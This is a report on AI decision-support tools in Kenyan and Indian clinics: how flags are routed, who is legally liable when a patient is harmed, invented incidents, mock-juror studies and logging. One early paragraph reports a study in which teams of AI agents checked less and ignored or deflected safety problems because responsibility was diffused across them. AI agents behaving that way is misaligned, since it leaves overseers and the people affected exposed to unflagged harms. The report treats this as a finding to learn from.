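### When everyone relies on someone else

The officer in a telemedicine consultation may expect the software to ask about danger signs and the doctor to notice anything the software leaves out. The doctor may assume that the officer has examined the patient. Several layers of checking can therefore protect the patient less than one careful person would.

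Suppose a nurse working alone recognises 90% of very sick children, and a tool independently catches 80%. Together they would miss 2%. If she relies on the tool and her own rate falls to 70%, they would miss 6%. If her rate falls to 50%, they would miss 10%, the same as the nurse working alone, and below that the clinic would miss fewer children without the tool.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in teams of AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. Teams could act less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility was spread across agents, who checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Applying these findings to nurses is only an analogy, though the paper also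 draws on older research into human bystanders and the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A clinic could name one person for each kind of flag at almost no cost.

### Typing the same facts again

Double entry, the main obstacle in Kiambu, can take longer than dealing with false alarms. If two extra systems each need one minute of typing per patient for only a quarter of the clinic's 60 patients, the typing takes 30 minutes a day, slightly longer than dealing with the nine false flags.

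These times are assumed, since the accounts from India and Rwanda describe the burden without timing it. In Wadhwani AI's article, a TB health visitor in Chandigarh named Rabina says that getting a list directly from Ni-kshay has made her work easier. She also keeps a notebook of high-risk patients "just for my satisfaction" and says that not all her colleagues have time to do this. Before community health workers in Rwanda received the phone tool, they had to fill in multiple paper forms, according to *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers led digital integrated diseases*. A clinic could measure its own burden by timing staff for a few days before and after it adds a system.

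Connecting the systems removes the repeated typing, but it also spreads each mistake to every tool. Most clinics are still better off connecting them, because separate entries also create mistakes. Staff can limit the damage by measuring again before they act on a serious flag. A second temperature reading, for example, takes a minute and does not depend on what anyone typed.

### Who reads which flag

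The table below shows one way a clinic could route its flags. T marks parts that researchers have studied in a trial or direct comparison. U marks parts that are already in use somewhere but have not been tested in this way. Unmarked parts are suggestions.

| Flag | First reader | Time limit | Backup | Audit | If power or internet fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger or error in a consultation | Treating clinician (T) | Before the patient leaves | Remote doctor who speaks to the patient (U) | Doctor re-examines a few patients, with and without flags (T) | Paper list of danger signs |
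| AI-suggested diagnosis in telemedicine | Remote doctor (U) | During the call | Second remote doctor | Compare a sample with later test results | Ordinary phone call or written referral |
| Possible TB | Community health officer (U) | Sputum sample the same day | TB health visitor | People still untested after a week | Offline cough app (U), paper register |
| TB patient at high risk | TB health visitor (U) | Three days | Treatment supervisor (U) | Flagged patients nobody has contacted | Printed weekly list |
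| Missed visit or high reading | Nurse (U) | Same day if dangerous, otherwise a week | Community health worker | Patients repeatedly left uncalled | Printed weekly list |
| Eye photograph that needs referral | Worker who took it (U) | Before the patient leaves (T) | Nurse phones within a week | Share who reach the hospital | Offline grading (U) |
| Possible outbreak | District surveillance officer (U) | Call to the clinic the same day | Named deputy | Time from first illness to first visit | Phone call and paper register |

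A T does not mean the arrangement works well. The Nairobi trial tested clinicians as first readers and found no clear benefit to patients. The Kano study shows that re-examining patients can find faults in notes, but not that a clinic has the resources to do it every week. The best result came from Rwanda, where immediate eye-screening results raised attendance. None of these trials tested several tools together.

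The backup matters because staff are often away. The average absence rate in the African surveys was 35%. At that rate, the first reader and the backup would both be away on about one day in eight, assuming their absences are unrelated. In a clinic with one nurse, the backup has to be someone outside the building, and the software should automatically pass on any flag that is still unread when its time limit expires.

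The fallback has to work without the systems that have failed. Sambodhi, an Indian consultancy, reports that patchy internet and power cuts interrupt eSanjeevani sessions. The district TB officer in Wadhwani AI's article says not all health workers have access to a laptop or phone. Rabina's notebook duplicates the app, but it would still work in a power cut. A weekly printout would give her colleagues the same protection without their having to copy entries by hand.

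The person in charge of the clinic should keep the table up to date and count unread flags each week. If staff regularly miss the time limits, the clinic should set a tool to flag less often, or switch one off, before adding another tool.

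## What the law says about responsibility in Kenya and India

A clinic can choose who reads each flag, but the law decides who is liable when a patient is harmed. Neither Kenya nor India has a law specifically on harm caused by medical AI, so courts would have to apply general rules on negligence, consumer rights and data protection. No court in either country appears to have decided a case about a patient harmed by AI decision support.

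### What the Nairobi approvals covered

Four bodies approved Agweyu and colleagues' trial of AI Consult: the ethics committee of Amref Health Africa (a Nairobi-based health charity), Nairobi and Kiambu counties, and Kenya's national science commission. The ethics committee was responsible for protecting participants, for example by checking how researchers would obtain consent and report harm. The counties authorised research in clinics in their areas, and the science commission licensed the research. An independent safety board also reviewed the data after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

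The Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope. Agweyu and colleagues do not give the Board's reasons. One may be that Kenya's *Pharmacy and Poisons Act* defines a clinical trial as a study of pharmaceutical products. Another may be that Kenya then had little guidance specific to software, which it covered only under general device rules.

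As a result, no device regulator had to judge whether the evidence justified using AI Consult in everyday care, approve changes to its model or instructions, or collect reports of harm after the trial. The trial's approvals covered 12 weeks of enrolment and the follow-up, but Penda had been using the first version of the tool since February 2024. Patients in the trial gave written consent after hearing that an AI tool would assist the clinician, but the approvals did not require Penda to ask its other patients for consent.

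Agweyu and colleagues state that clinicians kept full responsibility for decisions about patients. This statement describes how the trial organised care, and it would not stop a court from also holding Penda or a supplier liable.

### New rules for medical software

In April 2026 the Board set out a guideline that treats software as a medical device in its own right. Reports disagree about whether the guideline is final. The Star (2026) reported that the Board had published it and that makers now had to prove that their software was safe and accurate. *Kenya tightens oversight of medical device software* (Ouma, 2026) called it draft guidance, and in May *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the Board as drafting the rules.

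According to Ngugi, the guideline covers AI systems that help clinicians make medical decisions, as AI Consult does. Developers would have to provide clinical evidence, monitor the software in use and report to the Board every year. They would also have to be able to trace an output to the software version and data behind it. For AI Consult, that should mean keeping every version of Penda's instructions to the model, because changing them can change which patients get a red flag.

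A Board official told The Star that developers must also show that data will stay in Kenya and not go to third parties. If the Board applied this rule to the notes that AI Consult sends to OpenAI, even though they contain no names, Penda would have to change how the tool works.

If a developer broke the Board's rules, an injured patient could use that as evidence of negligence. The Board's approval would not itself provide the patient with compensation.

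### Data protection and digital health law

Kenya's *Data Protection Act*, passed by Parliament in 2019, classifies health information as sensitive personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and one that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. Both have to register, as the law firm Clyde & Co (2026) explains. Penda is probably the controller of its patients' records. Its EMR supplier is probably a processor, and so is OpenAI if it receives personal data and uses them only as Penda instructs.

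Section 49 of the Act allows sensitive personal data to leave Kenya only with the patient's consent and appropriate safeguards. Removing names only partly solves this problem. If possible identifiers appeared as often as Penda found them in its research notes, a year's visits would produce about 200 notes containing them.

Section 35 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision significantly affects them. AI Consult should satisfy this rule because a clinician makes the decision. A chronic-disease list may not, because if nobody looks at the patients ranked too low for the nurse to phone, the software has in effect decided who does not get a call.

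Patients can claim compensation under section 65 for damage, including distress, that results from a breach of the Act. That would help someone whose HIV status leaked, but bad medical advice is not in itself a breach of data protection law.

It is also uncertain whether Kenya's Data Protection Commissioner can award this compensation. Kenyan Digest's *High Court Questions ODPC Power to Award Compensation, Sets Aside KSh1.25m Award* reports that the High Court set aside the Commissioner's order for a Nairobi healthcare business to pay 1.25 million shillings (about US$9,600). Justice Francis Andayi doubted that Parliament had given the Commissioner this power, but left the regulation in force until someone challenges it directly. Earlier awards, including more than 30 million shillings in 2025, also stand.

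Parliament of Kenya's *Digital Health Act* (2023) created a Digital Health Agency, whose tasks include certifying digital health software. Kenya Gazette's *The Digital Health (Health Information Management Procedures) Regulations, 2025* (2025) base certification on whether software complies with the national health information system, to keep that system reliable and secure. Certification does not mean that a tool's medical advice has been approved, so certified software could still recommend the wrong antibiotic.

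The regulations also require controllers to report a data breach to the Agency within 48 hours of learning of it, and to report what they have done about it within another 72 hours. Failing to report a breach is an offence.

Record-keeping could matter more to an injured patient. Under the regulations, controllers must log every user's actions in the national system, with the time and the user's identity, and keep the logs for at least 20 years. Such a log could show that a red flag appeared at 10:14 and that the clinician dismissed it four seconds later. But the rule applies to the national system, and a private clinic's EMR may record its flags elsewhere. Unless another rule or a contract requires the clinic to keep those records, the best evidence could be lost before the patient asks for it.

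### Clinical officers and their licences

Kenya's *Clinical Officers (Training, Registration and Licensing) Act* (2017) allows the Clinical Officers Council to refuse to renew an officer's annual licence, cancel it, or suspend it for up to 12 months if the officer is guilty of professional misconduct or breaks the Act's rules.

The clinical officer is therefore the only person in the chain from model to patient who could lose their licence to work when nobody responds to a red flag. The Council can take that licence away, but this does not pay for the patient's treatment, and it does not deal with a manager who gave the officer too many patients or a supplier whose software hid the flag.

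### Kenya's stalled AI bill

Kenya has no AI statute in force, according to Chambers and Partners' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026). Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which had its first reading in April 2026, would classify AI used in healthcare as high risk. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), both the supplier of a system and the organisation that uses it would then have to assess its risks beforehand and make its decisions traceable, and a qualified person would have to be able to override its output where safety was at stake. The supplier and the organisation would also have to keep records of inputs and outputs for at least five years, according to Chambers and Partners, which would help a patient find out what the AI had advised.

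Using a high-risk system without a risk assessment could bring a fine of up to five million shillings (about US$38,000), two years in prison, or both. Directors who knew of an offence and did not exercise due diligence would also be guilty. The digest does not mention compensation for people who are harmed, and analysts cited in Mwanaspoti's *Why gaps in AI Bill could expose Kenya to data exploitation risks* also see a gap on liability.

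The bill may never become law. A Senate committee rejected it in October over concerns that its penalties and compliance rules could stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the committee wants a national policy first and that the High Court has set a deadline of 13 May 2027 for a framework on AI.

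### Whom a Kenyan patient could sue

In Kenya, an injured patient would mainly claim under the law of negligence, which the country inherited from English common law. The patient must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. Article 46 of the constitution also gives consumers a right to compensation for injury from defective goods or services provided by public bodies or private businesses. How either rule applies to clinical AI is untested.

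| Possible defendant | Likely claim | What the patient would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Negligence | A reasonably competent clinical officer would have acted differently, and this would probably have prevented the injury |
| Clinic owner | Liability for staff, its own negligence, or a defective service | An employee was negligent, or the clinic's training, staffing or use of the tool was unsafe |
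| Supplier of the record system | Negligence or a defective product | A software fault, such as a missing pop-up, caused the injury |
| Developer of the AI model | Negligence or a defective product | The developer should have prevented the bad advice, and the advice caused the injury although a clinician could have rejected it |
| Government | Negligence in a public clinic, or breach of constitutional rights | Public staff were negligent, or the state failed in a specific duty to the patient |

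The clinic owner is usually the most practical party for a patient to sue. An employer is generally liable for its staff's negligence at work, so the patient doesn't first have to establish whether the nurse or the manager was more at fault. The clinic also holds the records and is more likely than a clinical officer to have insurance.

Showing that a clinician ignored a red flag would not be enough to prove negligence. Clinicians in the Nairobi trial seldom followed red flags fully, so a defendant could argue that competent colleagues often do the same. The patient could answer that the trial's expert panel judged most of the clinicians' responses unjustified. The court would have to decide what reasonable care required for that patient, and it might find the common practice unreasonable.

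A record of the flags could help either side. A red flag shows that the clinician was warned. If the tool showed a green tick, the clinician could argue that nothing suggested a problem, although a careful clinician is still supposed to notice a child who is struggling to breathe.

Causation may be the hardest part. In a civil case, the patient must show that the negligence more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a child with pneumonia has a 5% chance of dying if the clinician acts on a red flag and an 8% chance if the clinician ignores it. If clinicians ignore the flag for 100 such children, eight die, five of whom would have died anyway. The ignored flag accounts for three deaths in eight, or 37.5%, so on these figures alone the parents would lose. If ignoring the flag raised the risk to 12%, it would account for seven deaths in 12, or 58%, and they could win.

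The statistics support the patient's case only if the mistake at least doubled the risk. Evidence about the particular child can change that conclusion, but small clinics often lack the tests that would provide it. Most patients who sued a clinic for not having an AI tool would lose for the same reason. Even if AI Consult prevents as many treatment failures as the trial's uncertain estimate suggests, most of the failures in clinics without it would still have happened with it.

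A claim against the record-system supplier would need evidence of a technical fault. During the trial, a configuration error gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were not supposed to have it. The error affected 45 visits, and staff quickly found and corrected it. The opposite error, hiding flags from clinicians who relied on them, could injure patients, and the clinicians might not notice that the flags were missing.

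The model developer is the hardest party to sue. It may be based abroad, and its contract is with the clinic or the software supplier, not the patient. It can argue that Penda wrote the instructions, that the clinical officer typed an incomplete note, and that the officer was free to reject the advice. The patient would probably need an expert to reconstruct the model's input and output, and the developer may have withdrawn that version by then.

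Patients of public clinics in Kenya also have less time to sue. The limit for a negligence claim is usually three years, but it is 12 months for a claim against the government. A patient whose diabetes the clinic missed could easily learn of the mistake after the 12 months have passed.

### Which Indian rules bind

In December 2025 India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare told parliament that its health AI tools strictly follow laws and guidelines. It named two statutes and three policy documents without distinguishing compulsory rules from guidance. It did not mention the medical device rules, and none of the five documents sets out who pays for an injury caused by wrong medical advice.

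| Rule | Does it bind? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Telemedicine Practice Guidelines, 2020 | Yes, for doctors | Limits what AI may do in a remote consultation |
| Medical Devices Rules, 2017 | Yes, for manufacturers, importers and sellers | Licences for devices, including medical software |
| Consumer Protection Act, 2019 | Yes | Compensation for poor services and defective products |
| Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 | Yes, but its main duties are due to start in May 2027 | Use and security of personal data |
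| Information Technology Act, 2000 | Yes | Includes compensation for careless data security |
| Indian Council of Medical Research ethics guidelines on AI, 2023 | No, though ethics committees can apply them to research | Safety, consent, accountability and human oversight |
| AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | No | General principles for AI |
| National strategy for AI in health, 2026 | No | Government plans and priorities |

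India's Telemedicine Practice Guidelines bind doctors because they are an appendix to the regulations on doctors' professional conduct. They forbid AI to counsel patients or prescribe medicines. AI may support a doctor's assessment, but the doctor must deliver the final advice or prescription. The medical regulator can blacklist a platform that breaks the guidelines, and doctors may not use a blacklisted platform for telemedicine.

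The diagnosis software in eSanjeevani fits these limits because it makes suggestions to a doctor. The guidelines do not specify how carefully the doctor must check a suggestion. A doctor who accepted one without reading the patient's symptoms would still be the prescriber, but could be negligent. The rule also gives less guidance on the decision-support app for community health officers, who are not doctors and may use it with a patient in the room.

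India has treated software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device since April 2020, well before Kenya's 2026 guideline. Licensing became compulsory for lower-risk devices in October 2022 and for higher-risk ones a year later. The national drug regulator published draft guidance on medical software in October 2025. Whether a particular tool needs a licence depends on its intended use. In its answer, the ministry did not mention licences for any of its tools.

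India's new data protection law will do little for injured patients. Its penalties go to the state, and when its main duties take effect, it will also remove the section of the Information Technology Act that lets people claim compensation for careless data security.

### Claims in India

In *Jacob Mathew v State of Punjab* (2005), India's Supreme Court judged a professional by the standard of an ordinary competent member of that profession. It also held that a criminal conviction requires a higher degree of negligence, gross negligence, than a civil claim does. A nurse would therefore have to act as a competent nurse would, and using software that suggests specialist diagnoses does not automatically raise that standard to a specialist's.

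Under India's 2023 criminal code, causing death by negligence carries up to five years in prison, but the maximum is two years for a registered doctor carrying out a medical procedure. The lower maximum does not apply to nurses or community health officers, although they often work where no doctor is present.

In India, patients who pay for care can take a clinic to a consumer commission, which is meant to be quicker and simpler than a civil court. In *Indian Medical Association v V.P. Shantha* (1995), the Supreme Court excluded services that a facility provides free to everyone, so patients at most public primary health centres cannot take complaints about treatment to a commission. They can sue in the civil courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *State of Haryana v Santra* (2000), a case about a failed sterilisation, that the state can be liable for its employees. Patients can also bring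 a constitutional claim. In *Paschim Banga Khet Mazdoor Samity v State of West Bengal* (1996), the court awarded compensation to a man with a head injury after several government hospitals failed to treat him.

A patient may also be able to claim against the software supplier or model developer under the Consumer Protection Act. A manufacturer can be liable for a design defect or for inadequate instructions and warnings. The patient has to prove the defect and show that it caused the injury. A court might first have to decide whether software is a "product", since the Act's definition refers to articles, goods and substances.

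The Act also has exceptions that suit AI companies. A manufacturer is not liable for inadequate warnings if only experts may legally use the product and it took reasonable steps to warn them. A component maker is also not liable if it gave the necessary warnings to the company that bought the component. If a model developer warned the software company, and the software company warned the doctor, a patient who never saw a warning would therefore have no claim against either company for inadequate warnings.

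The government employs many of eSanjeevani's staff, runs the platform and had its own AI centre build the diagnosis software. An injured patient would so have less trouble deciding whom to sue, but would still have to show what went wrong and that it caused the injury.

### Compensation without proof of fault

WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) raises the option of no-fault compensation funds for patients injured through the use of AI. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which handle images and other data as well as text, also calls for ways to compensate people these systems harm. It discusses rules that would make claims easier to prove, such as presuming that a company's breach of duty caused the injury. Both documents advise governments but give patients no right to sue.

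In *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems* (2025), WHO's European office found that only four of the 50 countries surveyed had liability standards for AI in health. The survey did not cover Kenya or India. The European Union's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove.

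Under a no-fault scheme, patients could be compensated without showing that anyone was careless. New Zealand has compensated people for treatment injuries this way for decades, and an international programme did the same for serious side effects of Covid vaccines in poorer countries. If a patient were harmed in a small clinic that used AI, the scheme would avoid a long argument between the clinical officer, the clinic and two software companies, none of whom may have been clearly negligent.

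The cost of compensation depends on how often AI causes serious harm, which nobody knows. If it injured one patient in 2,000, paying each injured patient $1,000 would cost 50 cents per visit, more than 12 times the fee for the model. If it injured one in 100,000, the same payments would cost one cent per visit.

A fund would still have to decide which injuries count. Vaccine schemes can be guided by known side effects and the time since the injection. But when an AI tool misses a case of meningitis, the disease causes the injury, and the fund has to decide whether a correct flag would have changed the outcome. A fund for all serious treatment injuries would not have to separate the AI's part from the clinician's, but it would have many more claims to pay. Either kind would also need another way to make clinics and suppliers fix unsafe tools, such as higher contributions from those with more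 claims.

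## Who answers when a flag is missed or wrong

After a patient is harmed, a court asks who is liable, but a clinic that wants to prevent the next injury has to ask who could have prevented this one and whether they had the knowledge, time and authority to do it. The four incidents below are invented, but a clinic in Kenya or India could face any of them.

### A green tick and a child with sepsis

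A mother brings her feverish two-year-old son to a crowded clinic. The clinical officer takes his temperature and writes "fever two days, cough, alert", but does not count his breaths. The note checker shows a green tick, and the boy goes home with paracetamol. That night his parents rush him to hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A month earlier, the medical lead of the clinic's parent company had turned off the tool's warning for missing breathing rates because staff complained of too many warnings.

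The clinical officer had the best chance of preventing the harm, because counting the boy's breaths would have taken a minute and needed nobody's permission, though forty people were waiting. The medical lead knew nothing about this boy but knew the change would let some incomplete examinations through. The manager had decided how many clinicians would work that morning.

To separate these causes, an investigator needs the exact note the tool received, its green result and the instructions in force that day. A log that kept only yellow and red flags would not include this case. The investigator should rerun the note several times with the old instructions to see whether the change mattered, because an LLM can respond differently to the same note.

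### An overridden warning

A woman who is seven months pregnant has a headache and a blood pressure of 158/104. A red flag appears with advice to send her to hospital the same day for possible pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The clinician acknowledges the flag, gives her painkillers and asks her to come back in a week, but two days later she has a seizure.

The clinic's only blood-pressure cuff had been reading high all morning, and the clinician had twice asked for a new one. She should still have repeated the reading and tested the woman's urine for protein, but the manager had left her with an instrument she had good reason to distrust. If the woman had instead refused to travel because she could not afford the fare, the clinician could have urged her to go but could not have provided an ambulance.

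In all these versions, a basic log would contain the same red flag, click and unchanged plan. Repair requests, other patients' readings and the woman's own account could provide some of the missing information. A reason entered at the time would be better evidence than one the clinician gives after learning about the seizure.

### A wrong dose

A clinical officer prescribes a girl an epilepsy medicine that he uses about twice a year. The guideline gives a daily total to be split into three doses, but the tool treats that total as a single dose and flags his correct prescription as too low. He triples the dose, and the girl becomes so drowsy that she needs hospital treatment.

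He could have checked a dosing handbook in two minutes, but the tool had been right about doses for months. Whoever dispensed the medicine could also have caught the mistake. The supplier had replaced the AI model over the weekend without telling the clinic. Korom and colleagues describe AI Consult as "model-agnostic", meaning that Penda can easily substitute another model. That is useful when a better one comes out, but a new model can make mistakes that staff have never seen. The supplier could have delayed the change for testing.

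The investigator needs to know which model gave the advice and how the supplier had tested it. More urgently, other clinicians may have received the same advice, and a search of the log could find children who are still taking too much.

### A warning nobody read

On a Friday afternoon, chronic-disease software flags a man for same-day attention because a community health worker has recorded his blood pressure as 196/122. The nurse who reads these flags left that morning for a week's training, nobody is covering for her, and the man has a stroke on Sunday.

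The nurse could not act on a flag she never saw. The manager knew about the training and could have named a deputy. The supplier could have designed the software to pass unread flags to someone else, and the district could have required this when it bought the system. The community health worker who took the man's reading could have sent him to the clinic, but she may have trusted the software to raise the alarm. The staff rota and the time anyone opened the flag would show most of this.

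Doctors already worry about such cases. *Why aren't they used?* (Derksen, Le Noury and colleagues, 2026), a review of decision support for detecting cancer, quotes a British GP who said partners worried about legal trouble if patients learned that the practice had listed their risk and done nothing.

### The final-say argument

A common response to all four incidents is that the clinician had the final say and is therefore responsible. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a research review, found 13 papers that left responsibility with the clinician. Only two pointed out that suppliers and the people who design clinical workflows increasingly influence the decision.

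The argument assumes that the clinician had real authority to decide otherwise, enough information to judge the advice, and enough time to do so. The four incidents meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Incident | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child with sepsis | Yes | Available by counting his breaths | One minute, with forty people waiting |
| Pregnant woman | Could advise referral but not provide transport | A correct warning and an unreliable cuff | Enough to repeat the reading |
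| Wrong dose | Yes | In the handbook, but with little reason to look | Two minutes |
| Unread warning | Nurse was away | None | None |

The argument is strongest for the child with sepsis. It fails for the unread warning, because no clinician made a decision about it. Even when all the conditions hold and the clinician is responsible, others may be responsible too. The medical lead, for example, still has to answer for switching off the breathing-rate flag.

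An override button alone does not give a clinician real authority. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. An AI system offered them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. After a crash, people offered one action felt less responsible than the others, but those offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. These findings concern how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were, and nobody was in danger. Still, a clinician who has no ambulance to call and can only acknowledge a referral warning is in much the same position as the people offered one action.

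The doctors in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) felt they had to check every AI-written report in full, although they found only one minor concern in 24 cases. Clinicians who are expected to answer for every output need to be given time for this checking, even when the tool is good.

### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why blame often falls on people with little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

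One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level. An indirect reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but points out that designers had given them misleading instruments and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. A clinical officer reassured by a green tick could be in a similar position. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse blamed for failing to catch a chatbot's dangerous advice about medicines.

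Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about British law. Clinicians can end up liable for advice whose origins they cannot inspect, and a supplier's contract may prevent them from recovering any of the cost. Clinicians who harm a patient may also suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, think courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects, and want health services to decide who is responsible before adopting AI.

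Many clinicians expect to take the blame. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) found this among British doctors who had used mock AI tools in consultations with actors. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians for *It's still 100% on me* and found that uncertainty about liability would lead them to avoid an AI tool that recommended drugs. Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, warns in comments reported by Marks & Clerk that doctors may face a negligence claim whether they reject good AI advice or follow bad advice.

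### Why clinicians still have to answer

If clinicians could blame the software, some might examine patients less carefully. Participants in *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer* worried that doctors would feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. Respondents to a survey in Wales, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, feared that clinicians and the government would blame AI for their own mistakes.

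Patients also want a person they can question. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The mother of the boy with sepsis would want to know why nobody counted his breaths, and only the clinical officer can tell her what he saw and thought.

These are good reasons for clinicians to remain responsible for examining patients and explaining decisions. The evidence that shared responsibility would make them careless is weak because it is mostly opinion. The drone experiment doesn't support this claim either. People with only one available action felt less responsible but made better decisions, because the AI had removed only unsafe actions.

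The two sides are closer than they seem, because Lawton, Porter and Habli would still hold clinicians liable. Under their proposal, "Clinician responsibility plus", the people who design, supply and introduce a tool would share that liability. Until product liability law changes, they also want tools to give clinicians information, such as the risk of each option, rather than recommend a treatment. Clinicians would then do more of the reasoning, but this would not have helped the boy with sepsis, whose note lacked the information.

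### How mock jurors judge doctors

In practice, a correct AI flag can make a doctor's mistake look worse. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The researchers randomly varied what jurors learned about the AI:

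| Information about the AI | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The radiologist's defence suffered much more when the AI found the bleeding than it gained when the AI missed it. Jurors were also more forgiving when they knew the AI's error rate, which gives clinics a reason to measure how often their tools are wrong.

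Workflow also affects how mock jurors assign blame. The same research group gave 282 of them a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a bleed and the radiologist still missed it. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. The share fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The study can't show whether the difference came from reading the scan twice or from forming an opinion before seeing the AI's result. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, co-author Grayson Baird warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, which leads to extra tests and anxiety for patients.

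Two experiments have also tested how potential jurors judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited about 2,000 US adults. Each read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice on the dose of a cancer drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or five times that amount, and the patient was harmed in every version. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The table gives participants' average ratings of how reasonable the doctor's decision was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

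| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The 6.07 corrects an obvious misprint in the paper, which gives 60.07. All four groups rated doctors lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it. When the advice was unusual, accepting or rejecting it made little difference. Among US adults, the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.9 points to 0.7 between the two studies. Attitudes may have changed, but the studies also recruited people through different survey companies.

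All these experiments took place in rich countries, and the participants read short descriptions without hearing lawyers or debating with other jurors. The doctors described were hospital specialists, not clinical officers with patients waiting. Judges, not juries, decide negligence claims in Kenya and India. The German physicians may therefore be the closest comparison, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They too judged doctors more harshly for rejecting standard advice.

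If staff think every override will count against them, they may follow flags to protect themselves. That might do little harm where nearly all flags are sound, as in Nairobi. But 11 in 12 flags from the screening tool described at the start were false alarms, so following them would send many healthy people to hospital.

### Three ways to divide responsibility

A clinic can assign responsibility by role, by contract, or jointly through the clinic itself. Applied to the girl who received too much medicine, the options look like this:

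| Approach | Who answers for the wrong dose | What it requires beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| By role | Clinician for not checking, supplier for not testing the new model | A written list of who decides what | One nurse may hold several roles |
| By contract | Whoever the contract names | Terms on testing, notice, records and payment | Small clinics have little bargaining power |
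| Jointly through the clinic | The clinic answers to the family, then settles shares with the supplier | Insurance or savings, and access to the supplier's records | The clinic may pay for faults it cannot fix |

Dividing responsibility by role gives it to the people who have control, provided the list of roles includes people outside the consultation room. One respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wanted the hospital to be responsible, since clinicians often do not choose the tool. But a list of roles can still leave gaps, such as when nobody is responsible for noticing that the nurse's training coincides with the deputy's leave.

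A contract can bind the supplier without waiting for a new law. It should specify what the tool is for and what training the supplier will give. AI experts interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* thought that unclear training on a tool's scope could shift responsibility back to its developers. Lawton, Porter and Habli want suppliers to disclose where they tested the tool, the limits of its training data and its decision thresholds. A single clinic is unlikely to win such terms from a large company, so a county or ministry should negotiate for all its clinics.

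For patients, joint responsibility through the clinic is the best starting point. The girl's parents can take their questions to one place and don't have to work out which model was running on Monday. Inside the clinic, each decision still needs a named person responsible for it, or no one will take responsibility. The contract then lets the clinic recover the supplier's share of any claim. This arrangement would work badly for a small private clinic without insurance, because one serious claim could close it.

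### Logs, thresholds and model changes

All of these arrangements depend on records. For every visit, including those with a green result, a routine log should keep the clinician's note from before the AI's advice, the AI's reply and the final note. It should also record the model and instructions in use, when someone opened any flag and, if the clinician overrode it, why.

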